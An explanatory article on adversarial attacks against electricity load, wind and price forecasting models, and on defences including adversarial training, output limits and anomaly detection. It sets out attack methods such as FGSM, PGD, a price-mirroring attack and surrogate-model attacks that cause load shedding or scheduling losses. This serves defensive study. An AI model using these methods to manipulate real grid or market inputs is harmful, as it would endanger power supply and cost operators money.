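# Defending forecasting models against manipulated inputs: adversarial training, output limits and anomaly detection

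## How forecasting models work and how their inputs can be manipulated

A forecasting model predicts future values of a quantity from its past values and other relevant data. In the electricity sector, such models predict load (the demand for power), the output of wind and solar plants, and market prices. Grid operators use load forecasts to decide which power stations will run the next day. Battery owners use price forecasts to decide when to charge and discharge, and energy-intensive factories use them to decide when to produce. Anyone who can alter a model's input data therefore has some influence over these decisions, even without physical access to the power station or factory. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input data, chosen to make a forecast wrong in a way that serves an attacker. Researchers first noticed the problem in image recognition, and most attack and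 defence methods in energy forecasting come from that field.

### What goes in and what comes out

Most forecasting models take a sliding window of a series as input. A model for hourly load might use the last 168 hours to predict the next 24. An hour later, the window moves forward one hour and the model runs again, so each past hour appears in many successive windows.

Past electricity load is rarely enough to predict tomorrow's load, which also depends on tomorrow's weather. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) predicted Switzerland's total load from past load, temperature forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel, weather indicators (sunny, rainy, cloudy), and the hour, weekday and season.

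Wind power models depend even more on the weather. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) used two designs in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*. The design for single wind farms takes the last 12 hours of measured output and a wind-speed forecast, and predicts output for the next 8 hours. The design for the whole of Germany takes wind-speed forecasts as weather maps of 100 by 85 points, with five maps, or 42,500 input values, for each hour it predicts.

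In a day-ahead electricity market, one auction sets the prices for all of the following day. The German price model in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) uses day-ahead forecasts of load, onshore wind, offshore wind and solar output, together with the previous day's prices, to predict the next day's whole price profile at once. A widely available benchmark in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) uses prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier, forecasts for the day itself of two quantities that influence prices, the same forecasts from a day and a week before, and the day of the week. Its neural network has 241 inputs.

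Training means adjusting the model's internal parameters until its forecasts come close to what actually happened. There are several ways to measure "close":

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |forecast − actual|.
- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (forecast − actual)². Its square root, RMSE, is back in the original units.
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of |forecast − actual| ÷ |actual|, times 100.

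Suppose a load forecast misses by 100, 100 and 400 MW over three hours. The MAE is 200 MW. The MSE is 60,000, and its square root is about 245 MW, higher than the MAE because squaring gives the one large miss more weight. If the actual load was 8,000 MW in each hour, the MAPE is 2.5%.

Percentage error divides the error by the actual value, so it works for national load, which never comes near zero. It doesn't work for prices, because the Belgian, French and German series in the benchmark all contain zero and negative prices. Wind output also falls to zero in calm weather, so wind forecasters usually state RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

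These error measures are all averages. When analysts compute them on unmanipulated data, they get the model's clean error. A low clean error is a poor guide to how far carefully chosen inputs can move the forecast.

### Temperature data as a way in

A grid operator can keep its model and load records in-house, but its temperature forecasts come from an online weather service, over a connection the operator doesn't fully control. Chen and colleagues therefore attacked only the temperature forecasts, changing them by at most a few degrees.

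They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know the model's parameters, which makes the attack black-box. (In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely.) They tried two methods. In one, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, computes perturbations against the substitute, and relies on them also working on the real model. In the other, the attacker queries the real model and infers from its outputs how sensitive it is to each input. Changes of up to 4°F (about 2.2°C) raised the percentage error of three kinds of neural network as follows.

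| Model | Clean data | Attack through a substitute | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The attacker could also choose whether to push the forecast up or down. Changing the temperature by 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, on a load that normally lies between 6,500 and 9,500 MW.

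Raising the forecast and lowering it do different damage. Chen and colleagues fed the manipulated forecasts into a simulated power system with seven generators. The operator commits enough generators a day ahead to cover the forecast plus a 3% reserve, then has to meet the real load with those generators. If the forecast is too low, too few generators are running. In ten weeks of test data, 4°F changes to the temperature inputs led to load shedding (cutting off some customers) on 19 of 70 days (27%) with the substitute attack and 22 days (31%) with the query attack. On 86 to 90% of days, the committed generators could not raise their output fast enough to follow the real load.

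A forecast that is too high wastes money instead. Small temperature changes added little cost, mostly from starting extra generators. Larger changes sometimes produced a completely different schedule, and on some days the extra cost reached four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of around $72,000, adding roughly 17 to 21% to the cost of a full day.

These simulations favored the attacker in one respect, because the substitute model learned from exactly the same data as the real one. Chen and colleagues note that a smaller or different dataset could weaken that attack. The simulated system also had no transmission network. A follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added one, using a standard 14-node test grid with total capacity of more than one and a half times the yearly peak load.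 With clean forecasts, no load shedding occurred. When an attacker who knew the grid's layout changed temperature forecasts by 5°F, load shedding occurred on more than 100 of 122 test days, and on more than 40 days when the attacker altered the forecast for only one node. The spare capacity did not prevent the load shedding because the operator had not switched it on.

Those experiments used small networks from 2019, but the vulnerability persists. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) identify weather data as the weak entry point because it often comes from third-party services without rigorous cryptographic authentication. They substantially increased forecast error by altering only a few weather values.

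Securing the connection to the weather service would fix that vulnerability, but the service's own inputs can also be manipulated. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) showed that corrupted observations can change the extreme-weather forecasts of AI models of the type used in GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, while barely affecting the statistical properties of the observations. A price model's load, wind and solar inputs are themselves forecasts, and Kortmann and Cramer point out that an attack on any of them would indirectly affect the price forecast.

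### The attack budget

An attacker who changes a temperature by 40 degrees will get a very wrong forecast and a phone call from the control room. Studies therefore assume a limit, the attack budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make to any one input. The attack is then an optimisation problem. Let f be the forecasting model, x its inputs, y the value that actually occurs, δ the perturbation and L a measure of error such as MSE. The attacker looks for

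maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ whose entries lie between −ε and +ε.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on fixed data, whereas the attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the data to increase the error.

The attacker doesn't know y, because it lies in the future. In its place, Kortmann and Cramer use the model's own unmanipulated forecast plus a little random noise. Without the noise, the error would start at exactly zero, its minimum, where the gradient is also zero and can't guide the attack. Chao and colleagues take a reference value from past load profiles or from a substitute forecast.

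Most studies standardise each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and state ε in the resulting units. Readers have to convert ε back to the original units to judge how large a change it allows. For the wind models of Heinrich and colleagues, ε = 0.15 corresponds to about 0.5 m/s of wind speed, which should never change the output of a common type of turbine by more than 10% of rated power. On another dataset, 0.15 could be a trivial change or an obvious one, so values of ε from different studies are hard to compare.

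A budget is also only a rough measure of how noticeable a perturbation is, because it limits each input separately and ignores the relationships between inputs. Solar output at midnight is zero, so a perturbed forecast of 2 MW at midnight would reveal the attack even if 2 MW is well within the budget. Kortmann and Cramer remove such changes from their attacks. Attacks must also be consistent across sliding windows, since yesterday's load at noon appears in many overlapping windows but can have only one value. The usual methods compute a separate perturbation for every window, so they give the same hour several contradictory values. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, argue that nobody could carry out such an attack on real data. Results that ignore this constraint probably overstate the danger somewhat, but when Su, Bao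 and Zhang required the same perturbation for each hour across all windows, they could still badly degrade four state-of-the-art forecasting models.

### A worked example

For a linear model the attacker's problem has an exact answer. Take a forecast

2a − b + 0.5c

with three inputs and ε = 0.1. To push the forecast up as far as possible, raise a by 0.1 (which adds 0.2), lower b by 0.1 (adds 0.1) and raise c by 0.1 (adds 0.05). The largest possible shift is

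0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35.

Reversing all three changes lowers the forecast by the same amount. In general, the largest shift is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this formula to show that the largest shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. If a model has n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the largest shift is ε × m × n. With ε and m both equal to 0.1, three inputs allow a shift of 0.03, while the 241 inputs of the price benchmark would allow 2.41.

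Ordinary measurement errors don't add up like this because they push the forecast up about as often as down and mostly cancel. If each of those 241 inputs were off by 0.1 in a random direction, the typical shift would be around 0.16. A model can therefore work for years with noisy sensors and still be vulnerable to someone who chooses the direction of each error.

### Why a neural network needs a search

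How strongly a neural network's forecast responds to an input depends on the values of that input and all the others, rather than on a fixed weight for each input. Many relationships in energy data vary in this way. A warmer day lowers load in winter and raises it in summer, and a turbine that has reached its rated power produces no more when the wind picks up.

What an attacker can compute is the gradient, the list of slopes at one point. Each slope gives the change in the error for a tiny change in one input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if those slopes held across the whole budget and moves every input by the full ε in the harmful direction:

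x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y)).

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the inputs, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each slope. In the linear example, an attack to raise the forecast has signs +, − and +, and FGSM gives exactly the 0.35.

The linear formula can miss the effect of a perturbation on a neural network. For example, a network might forecast 2 × max(0, a − 0.05), which responds to the temperature input a only above a threshold, as demand for cooling does. When a is 0, the slope is zero, so the formula predicts that no perturbation has any effect. But raising a by the maximum allowed, ε = 0.1, lifts the forecast from 0 to 0.1.

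Many networks consist of a very large number of such linear pieces joined at thresholds. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from ordinary images to their FGSM-perturbed versions and found that it crosses many different linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. Goodfellow and colleagues' conjecture that networks behave almost linearly over small distances is therefore not literally true, but FGSM does damage often enough to make it plausible as a rule of thumb.

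Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the slopes after each one:

x(k+1) = clip( x(k) + α · sign(∇L(f(x(k)), y)) ).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and "clip" pulls any input that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. Usually it starts from a random point within the budget. The threshold example shows why: from a = 0 the search sees no slope and never moves, but a quarter of random starting points between −0.1 and 0.1 lie above the threshold, and from there it climbs straight to the maximum. The basic iterative method (BIM) is the same procedure without the random start. (Usage is loose here, and some energy papers write PGD when they start from the original input.)

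Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. It ended at nearly the same error each time, with no extreme outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would hardly do better. But they tested image classifiers, not forecasting models, and they grant that isolated worse points might exist. An attacker can therefore do at least as much damage as PGD finds, and perhaps more.

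### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

Maximising the error is only one possible aim. Heinrich and colleagues proposed the classification for forecasting that the rest of this field can borrow:

- An untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible, in whatever way. The attacker has no control over the outcome, and may end up with a forecast so odd that the operator discards it.
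- A semi-targeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible while keeping it inside bounds the attacker has chosen, for instance between 50% and 75% of a wind farm's capacity. Pushing a load forecast in one direction only, as in the Swiss experiments, belongs here as well.
- A targeted attack steers the forecast towards a particular pattern. The attacker replaces y with the desired forecast and minimises the error instead of maximising it.

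Kortmann and Cramer construct an attacker's target forecast by flipping the day's price profile around its average and exaggerating it, so that expensive hours look cheap to a factory planning its production. Such a forecast can do more harm than one with a larger error that keeps the hours in the correct order by price, and MAE and MSE don't measure this difference.

Keeping a model secret gives limited protection against manipulated inputs. FGSM and PGD are white-box methods because they need the model's gradient, but an attacker without access to the model can estimate the gradient by querying it. In the Swiss experiments, this query attack raised the recurrent network's error about as much as the white-box attack did. If the operator blocks queries, an attacker can still use a substitute model. That attack was weaker but still multiplied the error about six to eight times, with the advantage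 that the substitute shared the original model's training data. White-box tests remain the sensible default for judging a defence, since a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance can fail if a single file leaks.

### Manipulated inputs and corrupted training data

All of the attacks above are what the security literature calls evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the historical records that the model learns from, so it makes bad forecasts even from correct inputs. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) addresses poisoning of a load forecasting model based on linear regression. Its simulated attackers pick a share of the past load values at random and raise or lower them by a set percentage. The paper's fitting procedure counters this by giving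 little weight to suspicious records, but it does not protect a correctly fitted model from false inputs, such as a false temperature, at the time of the forecast.

The subject here is evasion, which means manipulating the inputs to a trained model. In practice, evasion can overlap slightly with poisoning, which means corrupting the training data. Some operators refit their price models every day on the latest data, so a manipulated input that nobody notices on Monday becomes part of the training data on Tuesday.

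### Where a defence can act

In the linear example, a defender can intervene in the model, in its output, or in the data and decisions around it. Training that halved the weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 would reduce the largest shift from 0.35 to 0.175, but it would also make forecasts worse on ordinary days if the original weights were right. A limit on the output leaves the weights unchanged and removes whatever part of the shift falls outside the plausible range. A check on the data that catches every input change larger than 0.05 halves the attacker's budget, and therefore the largest shift. A check on the resulting schedule can stop a bad decision after the forecast has gone wrong.

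## How a manipulated forecast becomes a costly decision

A price forecast can do harm only when someone acts on it. In industrial demand response, a plant that uses a lot of electricity produces more when power is cheap and less when it is expensive, and uses stored product to keep deliveries on schedule. The operator has to set the production schedule before knowing the prices, so a scheduling program finds the cheapest schedule at the forecast prices. The plant later pays the actual prices.

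A manipulated forecast costs the operator money only if it changes the schedule. A small error can change the schedule when a larger one would not, so a defence that reduces forecast error won't necessarily reduce the financial loss.

### A four-hour example

Suppose the true prices over four hours are 40, 60, 80 and 100 €/MWh. A plant must use 4 MWh in total, and between 0.5 and 1.5 MWh each hour. Running steadily at 1 MWh an hour costs €280. The table shows what happens with a correct forecast, one that is 50 €/MWh too high in every hour, and one that mirrors the prices around their average of 70 €/MWh.

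| Forecast | Forecast prices (€/MWh) | Mean absolute error | Schedule (MWh) | Planned cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | €240 | €240 |
| 50 too high | 90, 110, 130, 150 | 50 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | €440 | €240 |
| Mirrored | 100, 80, 60, 40 | 40 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | €240 | €320 |

The forecast with the larger error does no damage, but the mirrored forecast turns a saving of €40 into a loss of €40 compared with steady operation. The harmless forecast also has the higher mean squared error, at 2,500 compared with 2,000 for the harmful one.

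The planned cost is misleading too. An operator checking it would worry about the €440 but see nothing odd in the mirrored plan, because its planned cost is exactly the same as on an ordinary day.

Much smaller errors can also cost money if they change the schedule. If an attacker raises the second hour's forecast from 60 to 71 and lowers the third hour's from 80 to 69, the mean absolute error is only 5.5, but the two hours change places in the schedule and the plant pays €260.

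As a defence, an output limit caps every forecast price at €120. The forecast that was 50 too high becomes 90, 110, 120 and 120, and its mean absolute error falls from 50 to 40. The mirrored forecast is unchanged because all its prices are plausible and within the limit. Judged by forecast error, the limit is an improvement, but it saves the plant no money under either attack.

### Why a uniform shift is harmless, and when it isn't

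The result for the uniform shift doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Write p(t) for the forecast price in hour t, q(t) for the electricity the plant uses in that hour, and Q for the fixed total over the day. If an attacker adds the same amount k to every price, the planned cost of a schedule becomes

Σ (p(t) + k) · q(t) = Σ p(t) · q(t) + k · Q.

The extra term k · Q is the same for every schedule that uses the required total, so the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. In the example, k · Q is 50 × 4 = €200, which is the gap between the two planned costs of €440 and €240. Limits on storage or on how fast the plant can change its power do not change this, because they only determine which schedules are possible, and the shift adds €200 to all of them. Multiplying every price by the same positive number is harmless for a similar reason.

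The proof assumes that total electricity use is fixed, but efficiency losses break that assumption. Suppose a plant uses 10% more electricity when it varies its output than when it runs steadily, so the flexible schedule takes 4.4 MWh instead of 4 MWh to make the same amount of product. At the true prices, the flexible schedule costs €264 and steady operation costs €280. With €50/MWh added to every price, they appear to cost €484 and €480, so the operator runs the plant steadily and pays €280 instead of €264.

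The proof also fails for a plant that can move production between days. A false rise in all of Tuesday's forecast prices would push production into Wednesday, even if the forecast still ranked Tuesday's hours correctly by price.

Other decisions depend on the overall level of the forecast. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, for instance, load forecasts that were too low led to load shedding. Whether an error is dangerous depends on the decision the forecast is used for, so nobody can rank attacks or defences from the forecasts alone.

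### Two attacks on German price forecasts

Kortmann and Cramer tested this difference on a realistic price model. They trained a convolutional network on German day-ahead prices for 2023 and 2024, holding back November 2024 for testing. The network slides small filters along its inputs to pick out local patterns and has about 374,000 parameters, which is small by current standards. Both attacks are white-box and use BIM with ten steps.

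One attack is untargeted. The other, the mirror attack, steers the forecast towards a flipped and exaggerated price profile,

target(t) = μ − 3 · (p(t) − μ),

where μ is the day's average forecast price. For the four-hour example, the target would be 160, 100, 40 and −20.

The factor of 3 makes the attack more effective than a plain mirror image would, because a limited budget moves the forecast only part of the way. If every hour moves a fraction λ of the way to the target, the manipulated forecast is

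μ + (1 − 4λ) · (p(t) − μ).

The order of the hours reverses once λ exceeds one quarter. Below that, an evenly spread attack only flattens the price profile, and the cheapest schedule stays the same. Real perturbations move some hours more than others, so a few hours swap rank at a smaller λ. With a plain mirror image as the target, the bracket would be (1 − 2λ), and λ would have to exceed one half to reverse the order.

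The untargeted attack moved the forecasts two to three times as far as the mirror attack, in both absolute and squared error. Kortmann and Cramer measured these errors against the unmanipulated forecast, not the true prices. The untargeted attack moved the forecast mainly by pushing the whole day's prices up or down, while the mirror attack left the daily average roughly where it was.

They then passed the forecasts to a scheduling model of a generic plant with an average power of 1 MW. The plant could never run below half that power, could store three hours' worth of production, and had to start and end each day with its store half full. They varied its spare capacity from 5% to 50%. Without an attack, scheduling cut November's electricity cost by 3.2% with 5% spare capacity and by 8.3% with 50%, compared with steady operation.

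The ranking by forecast error reversed under attack. The untargeted attack barely changed costs up to ε = 0.1 (about a tenth of a standard deviation of each input), and the plant still kept more than 70% of its savings at ε = 0.5. The mirror attack raised costs moderately up to ε = 0.1 and eliminated the savings at ε = 0.5.

Plants with more spare capacity lost more money because their schedules followed the false prices more closely. Above ε = 0.35, the plant with the most spare capacity was the most expensive to run. Up to ε = 0.25, however, plants lost about the same share of their original savings regardless of spare capacity.

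Kortmann and Cramer explain the gap between the two attacks geometrically. The schedules a plant can follow form a shape with flat sides and corners. When cost is proportional to the electricity used, the cheapest schedule lies at one of the corners, and the forecast prices determine which one. Small price changes usually leave the same corner cheapest. An attack does damage only if it changes the relative prices of different hours enough to make another corner look cheaper.

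They also note that multiplying all prices by the same factor never changes the best corner. A uniform shift instead adds the same amount to every price, which is harmless because the daily total is fixed.

As a check, they counted how many of the variables that define the corner changed. At ε = 0.5, about 45% changed for the plant with the most spare capacity and 5% for the plant with the least. The mirror attack changed more of them than the untargeted attack did, in line with the costs.

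The false prices change only the cost that the program minimises, and the plant's physical limits still apply. The attacked plant therefore still delivers its product and stays within its power range, but it pays more for its electricity.

### The cost for four kinds of plant

Kortmann and Cramer repeated the test with models of four electrolysis processes, which use electricity to drive chemical reactions. Copper and aluminium plants make metal this way, and chlor-alkali plants make chlorine. The fourth splits water to make hydrogen and can shut down completely when prices are high. The table gives the totals for November 2024 and the extra costs caused by the mirror attack.

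| Process | Average power | Cost of steady operation | Savings without attack | Extra cost at ε = 0.05 | Extra cost at ε = 0.1 | Extra cost at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 15 MW | €1,233,000 | €81,000 (6.6%) | €1,200 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | 2.3 MW | €193,000 | €9,000 (4.7%) | €100 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | 90 MW | €7,412,000 | €305,000 (4.1%) | €3,500 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
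| Hydrogen | 100 MW | €8,235,000 | €896,000 (10.9%) | €10,100 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At ε = 0.1, the four plants lost between about 4% (copper) and 7% (chlor-alkali) of their savings.

At ε = 0.5, the copper plant lost three quarters of its savings, and the chlor-alkali and hydrogen plants lost almost nine tenths. Demand response left the aluminium plant about €96,500 worse off than steady operation would have. Its savings turned into losses once ε exceeded 0.375.

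The untargeted attack was again much weaker. All four plants kept nearly all their savings at ε = 0.1 and more than 60% at ε = 0.5. Three of the four have some efficiency losses, so the fixed-total proof doesn't hold exactly for them, but the losses evidently weren't large enough to make a shift in the price level very harmful.

The hydrogen plant can switch off, so its scheduling problem includes yes-or-no decisions and lacks the simple geometry of corners and flat sides. Kortmann and Cramer found no sign that this made the problem more or less vulnerable to attack. The strongest mirror attack changed just over 10% of the yes-or-no variables, and the strongest untargeted attack changed about 7%.

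The extra cost grows faster than the attack budget ε. Doubling ε from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplied the extra cost by about 2.4 for copper, 4 for hydrogen and 5 for aluminium. A fivefold increase from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplied it by 13 to 24.

The four-hour example suggests why. The first hours to swap order are those with similar prices, and confusing a €60 hour with an €80 hour costs much less than confusing a €40 hour with a €100 one. An input check that only halved the attacker's budget, from ε = 0.1 to 0.05, would remove about three quarters of the hydrogen plant's loss.

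### How far the 90% figure holds

The finding that plants keep over 90% of their savings depends on the value of ε at which an attack becomes noticeable. Kortmann and Cramer set this threshold at 0.1 after looking at plots of the original and manipulated inputs. Above it, the changes were fairly easy to see, mostly in the forecasts of solar and onshore wind output. At 0.5, the wind forecast had obvious jumps.

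This judgement assumes that a person is looking at a chart, but many plants run their forecasts with nobody watching. Without an automatic check on the data, an attacker could use ε = 0.5, and the right-hand column of the table would then apply. Kortmann and Cramer recommend automated anomaly detection, particularly against large perturbations.

These white-box attacks assume full knowledge of the price model, which a real attacker would seldom have, so the losses are probably overestimated in this respect.

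The mirror attack, however, is only a rule of thumb. It reverses the whole day without considering which hours the plant can move production between, so it wastes some of its budget on hours that don't affect the schedule. Kortmann and Cramer expect that attacks designed around the scheduling problem could cause larger losses. The 90% is therefore a result for one sensible attack, and an operator shouldn't treat it as a guaranteed minimum.

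Whether demand response stays profitable under attack also depends on the season. Kortmann and Cramer retrained the price model for each month of 2024, holding that month back as test data, and scheduled the generic plant with 50% spare capacity. The mirror attack at ε = 0.5 reduced the savings to around zero in the winter months, but demand response stayed profitable in the summer months.

They attribute the difference to solar power, which shapes the summer price profile so strongly that the attack has difficulty inverting it. Demand response also saves the most in summer. A November test therefore favours the attack, and losses over a full year would be a smaller share of the savings.

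### Attacking the decision directly

An attacker who doesn't know the price model can skip the price forecast. *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* (Cramer, 2024) simulates the owner of a 1,200 kWh battery who trades on the day-ahead market. The owner forecasts prices from residual load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, and a scheduling program decides when to charge and discharge.

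The attacker in this study doesn't know the price model or the scheduling program and never sees the price forecasts, but has a record of the residual load forecasts the company received and the trades it made. The attacker uses this record to train what Cramer calls an adversarial surrogate model, a substitute for the entire process from load forecast to trade.

An attacker can get useful gradients from the substitute but not from the exact scheduling program. As prices change, the program's solution stays at one corner of the feasible region and then jumps to another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The substitute is a neural network trained to imitate the program, and its output changes smoothly. It also relates the inputs directly to the trades, so the attacker no longer has to guess which forecast errors are expensive.

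Cramer used FGSM to push a battery's trades towards their historical average, reasoning that a battery earns money only by varying its trades. On 1 July 2019, the unattacked battery charged between midnight and 4 am, when electricity was cheap, and discharged between 5 and 7 am, when prices peaked. Under attack, it charged between 6 and 7 am, at the peak price.

Over the whole of 2019, profits from using the two neural-network price models fell quickly as the attack budget grew, then turned into losses. These losses show that the attack led the battery's owner to buy at high prices and sell at low ones, since a battery that never traded would have lost nothing.

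According to Kortmann and Cramer, *A black-box adversarial attack on demand side management* (Cramer and Gao, 2024) was the first study of such attacks on industrial demand response and battery trading. Cramer and Gao found that an attacker could cause significant economic losses without explicit knowledge of the price or scheduling model.

Part of the reason the battery results look much worse than the plant results is that the two studies express losses differently. In the four-hour example, the best schedule is equivalent to steady operation plus a small battery that charges an extra 0.5 MWh in each of the two cheap hours and discharges it in the two expensive ones. The €40 saving is the profit this battery would make from those trades.

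Lost profits from flexibility look small next to a plant's total electricity bill because its basic consumption is large. The ε = 0.1 attack cost the hydrogen plant €40,900, which added about 0.6% to its bill but reduced its gains from flexibility by almost 5%. The rest of the difference between the studies is harder to explain, because they used different years, inputs and attacks.

Adding the same amount to every forecast price can also change a battery owner's decision, because the battery loses some electricity each time it charges and discharges and so sells less than it buys. With a battery that returns 90% of the electricity it takes in, buying 1 MWh at €60 and selling 0.9 MWh at €70 earns €3. If an attacker adds €50 to both forecast prices, the same trade appears to lose €2, and the owner skips it.

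This may help to explain why an earlier conference abstract, Cramer's *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, reported considerable losses for a battery under an attack that simply maximised the change in the price forecast. The same kind of attack later did little harm to the plants. FGSM may be another reason for the battery's losses. Kortmann and Cramer note that it produces spikier perturbations than BIM, and spikes can change the order of neighbouring hours.

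Engineers can limit how wrong a model of a chemical process can be by combining it with physical equations. Cramer also warns in the abstract that such safeguards do not apply to price forecasting, where the model has to extrapolate.

Cramer's 2024 study proposes no defence, but profits fell significantly more slowly under attack with one of its three price models, a LASSO regression, than with the neural networks. LASSO is a linear model whose training penalises the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Cramer explains that this penalty shrinks the weights so much that a constant term dominates the forecast, and changing the inputs doesn't affect that term.

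The explanation fits the formula for linear models, because LASSO training limits the sum of absolute weights, and an attacker needs that sum to be large.

When there was no attack, the LASSO model earned significantly less than the neural networks, because a forecast that hardly responds to manipulated inputs also hardly responds to real news. Whether its robustness is worth the lower earnings depends on how often attacks happen.

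Suppose, using invented numbers, that the neural network earns €100 on a normal day and loses €100 on a day with an attack, while the LASSO model earns €60 on a normal day and €40 on a day with an attack. If attacks occur on a share s of days, the network earns 100 − 200s euros a day on average and the LASSO model earns 60 − 20s. The LASSO model earns more on average only if attacks occur on more than about 22% of days.

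## How adversarial training works

The LASSO model in Cramer's battery study withstood attacks better than the neural networks, but only as a side effect of training that kept its weights (its internal parameters) small. In adversarial training, the developer deliberately trains for this robustness by attacking the model throughout the process and adjusting its weights so that the attacks do less damage.

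### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the smallest average error on past records. Adversarial training lets an imaginary attacker alter every record as harmfully as the budget allows, and looks for the weights with the smallest average error after that:

minimise over θ the average, over all records (x, y), of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y).

The maximum is taken over all perturbations δ whose entries lie between −ε and +ε. Finding it is the same problem that an attacker solves, here nested inside the developer's minimisation problem. Mądry and colleagues built their defence on this min-max objective and trace the idea to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in 1939 and 1945.

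If the maximum is small for a record, no perturbation of that record within the budget can do much harm, whatever the attacker's method or goal, so the developer has to guess only the budget. This guarantee covers only the training records. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that errors on newly perturbed data are often much larger than the worst-case errors during training.

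The choice of L also matters, because training with mean squared error limits the squared error that a mirror attack can cause, but even a small error can swap two hours in a schedule. A developer who cares about the electricity bill could instead use the cost of the resulting schedule as L. This would require a smooth approximation of the scheduling program, such as Cramer's surrogate.

### One round of training

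Each round works on a small batch of past records:

1. Take a batch of input windows together with the values that actually followed them.
2. Attack the current model. For each window, search for the perturbation within the budget that raises the error most, usually with PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed inputs, leaving the actual values unchanged.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
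5. Go on to the next batch, and repeat until the model has seen all the data many times.

The linear forecast 2a − b + 0.5c illustrates one round. Suppose a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, and the actual value was 0.8. The forecast is 1, so the residual is 0.2 and the squared loss is 0.04. If each input can change by at most ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation raises a and c by 0.1 and lowers b by 0.1. This raises the forecast by 0.35 to 1.35 and the squared loss to 0.55² = 0.3025.

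The slopes of this loss with respect to the three weights are 1.21, 0.99 and 0.11. Subtracting 0.1 times each slope from its weight changes the weights from 2, −1 and 0.5 to about 1.88, −1.10 and 0.49, and the worst-case loss falls to about 0.13.

The clean forecast is now 0.78, slightly too low, so the most harmful perturbation has the opposite signs from before. The old perturbation would give a loss of only 0.11. The standard method computes new perturbations in every round because the most harmful ones change as the weights change.

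### Why the gradient at the worst perturbation is enough

Changing the weights affects the worst-case loss directly and also changes which perturbation is worst. Step 4 accounts for only the first effect. Danskin's theorem (1967) justifies this. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss with the worst perturbation held fixed.

A simple example shows why the gradient can be computed with the worst perturbation held fixed. Let the loss be wδ − δ²/2, where the weight w and the perturbation δ are both between −1 and 1. The loss is highest at δ = w, where it equals w²/2. At w = 0.6, this worst-case loss is 0.18 and its slope with respect to w is 0.6. Holding δ at 0.6 and changing only w gives the same slope. Changing w also shifts the worst δ, but the loss is flat in δ at its maximum, so a small shift does not affect the slope.

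This argument fails away from the peak. If the search stops at δ = 0.3, the loss is 0.135, three quarters of the true maximum, but the slope is only 0.3, half the correct value. If the search stays at δ = 0, the slope is zero and the weights don't change.

Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Their loss has kinks where one linear piece meets another, and PGD may end at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that updating the network with the gradient at a local maximum still lowers the worst loss in the region around it, and in their experiments the loss on perturbed images fell steadily. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly states that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an approximate search, but that training works in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Non-convex Min-Max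 Optimization* (2020), however, states that methods based on the theorem need an accurate maximum, which generally can't be found for problems of this type.

Adversarial training also has difficulty when two perturbations are equally harmful. Suppose the forecast is w × a, with a = 1, an actual value of 2 and ε = 0.1. At w = 2 the clean forecast is perfect, and raising or lowering a by 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.04. The slope of this loss with respect to w is 0.44 when a is raised and −0.36 when a is lowered. Reducing w therefore decreases the loss for the raised input but increases it for the lowered one, and increasing w does the reverse. Any training step based on only one of the two perturbations increases the worst-case loss.

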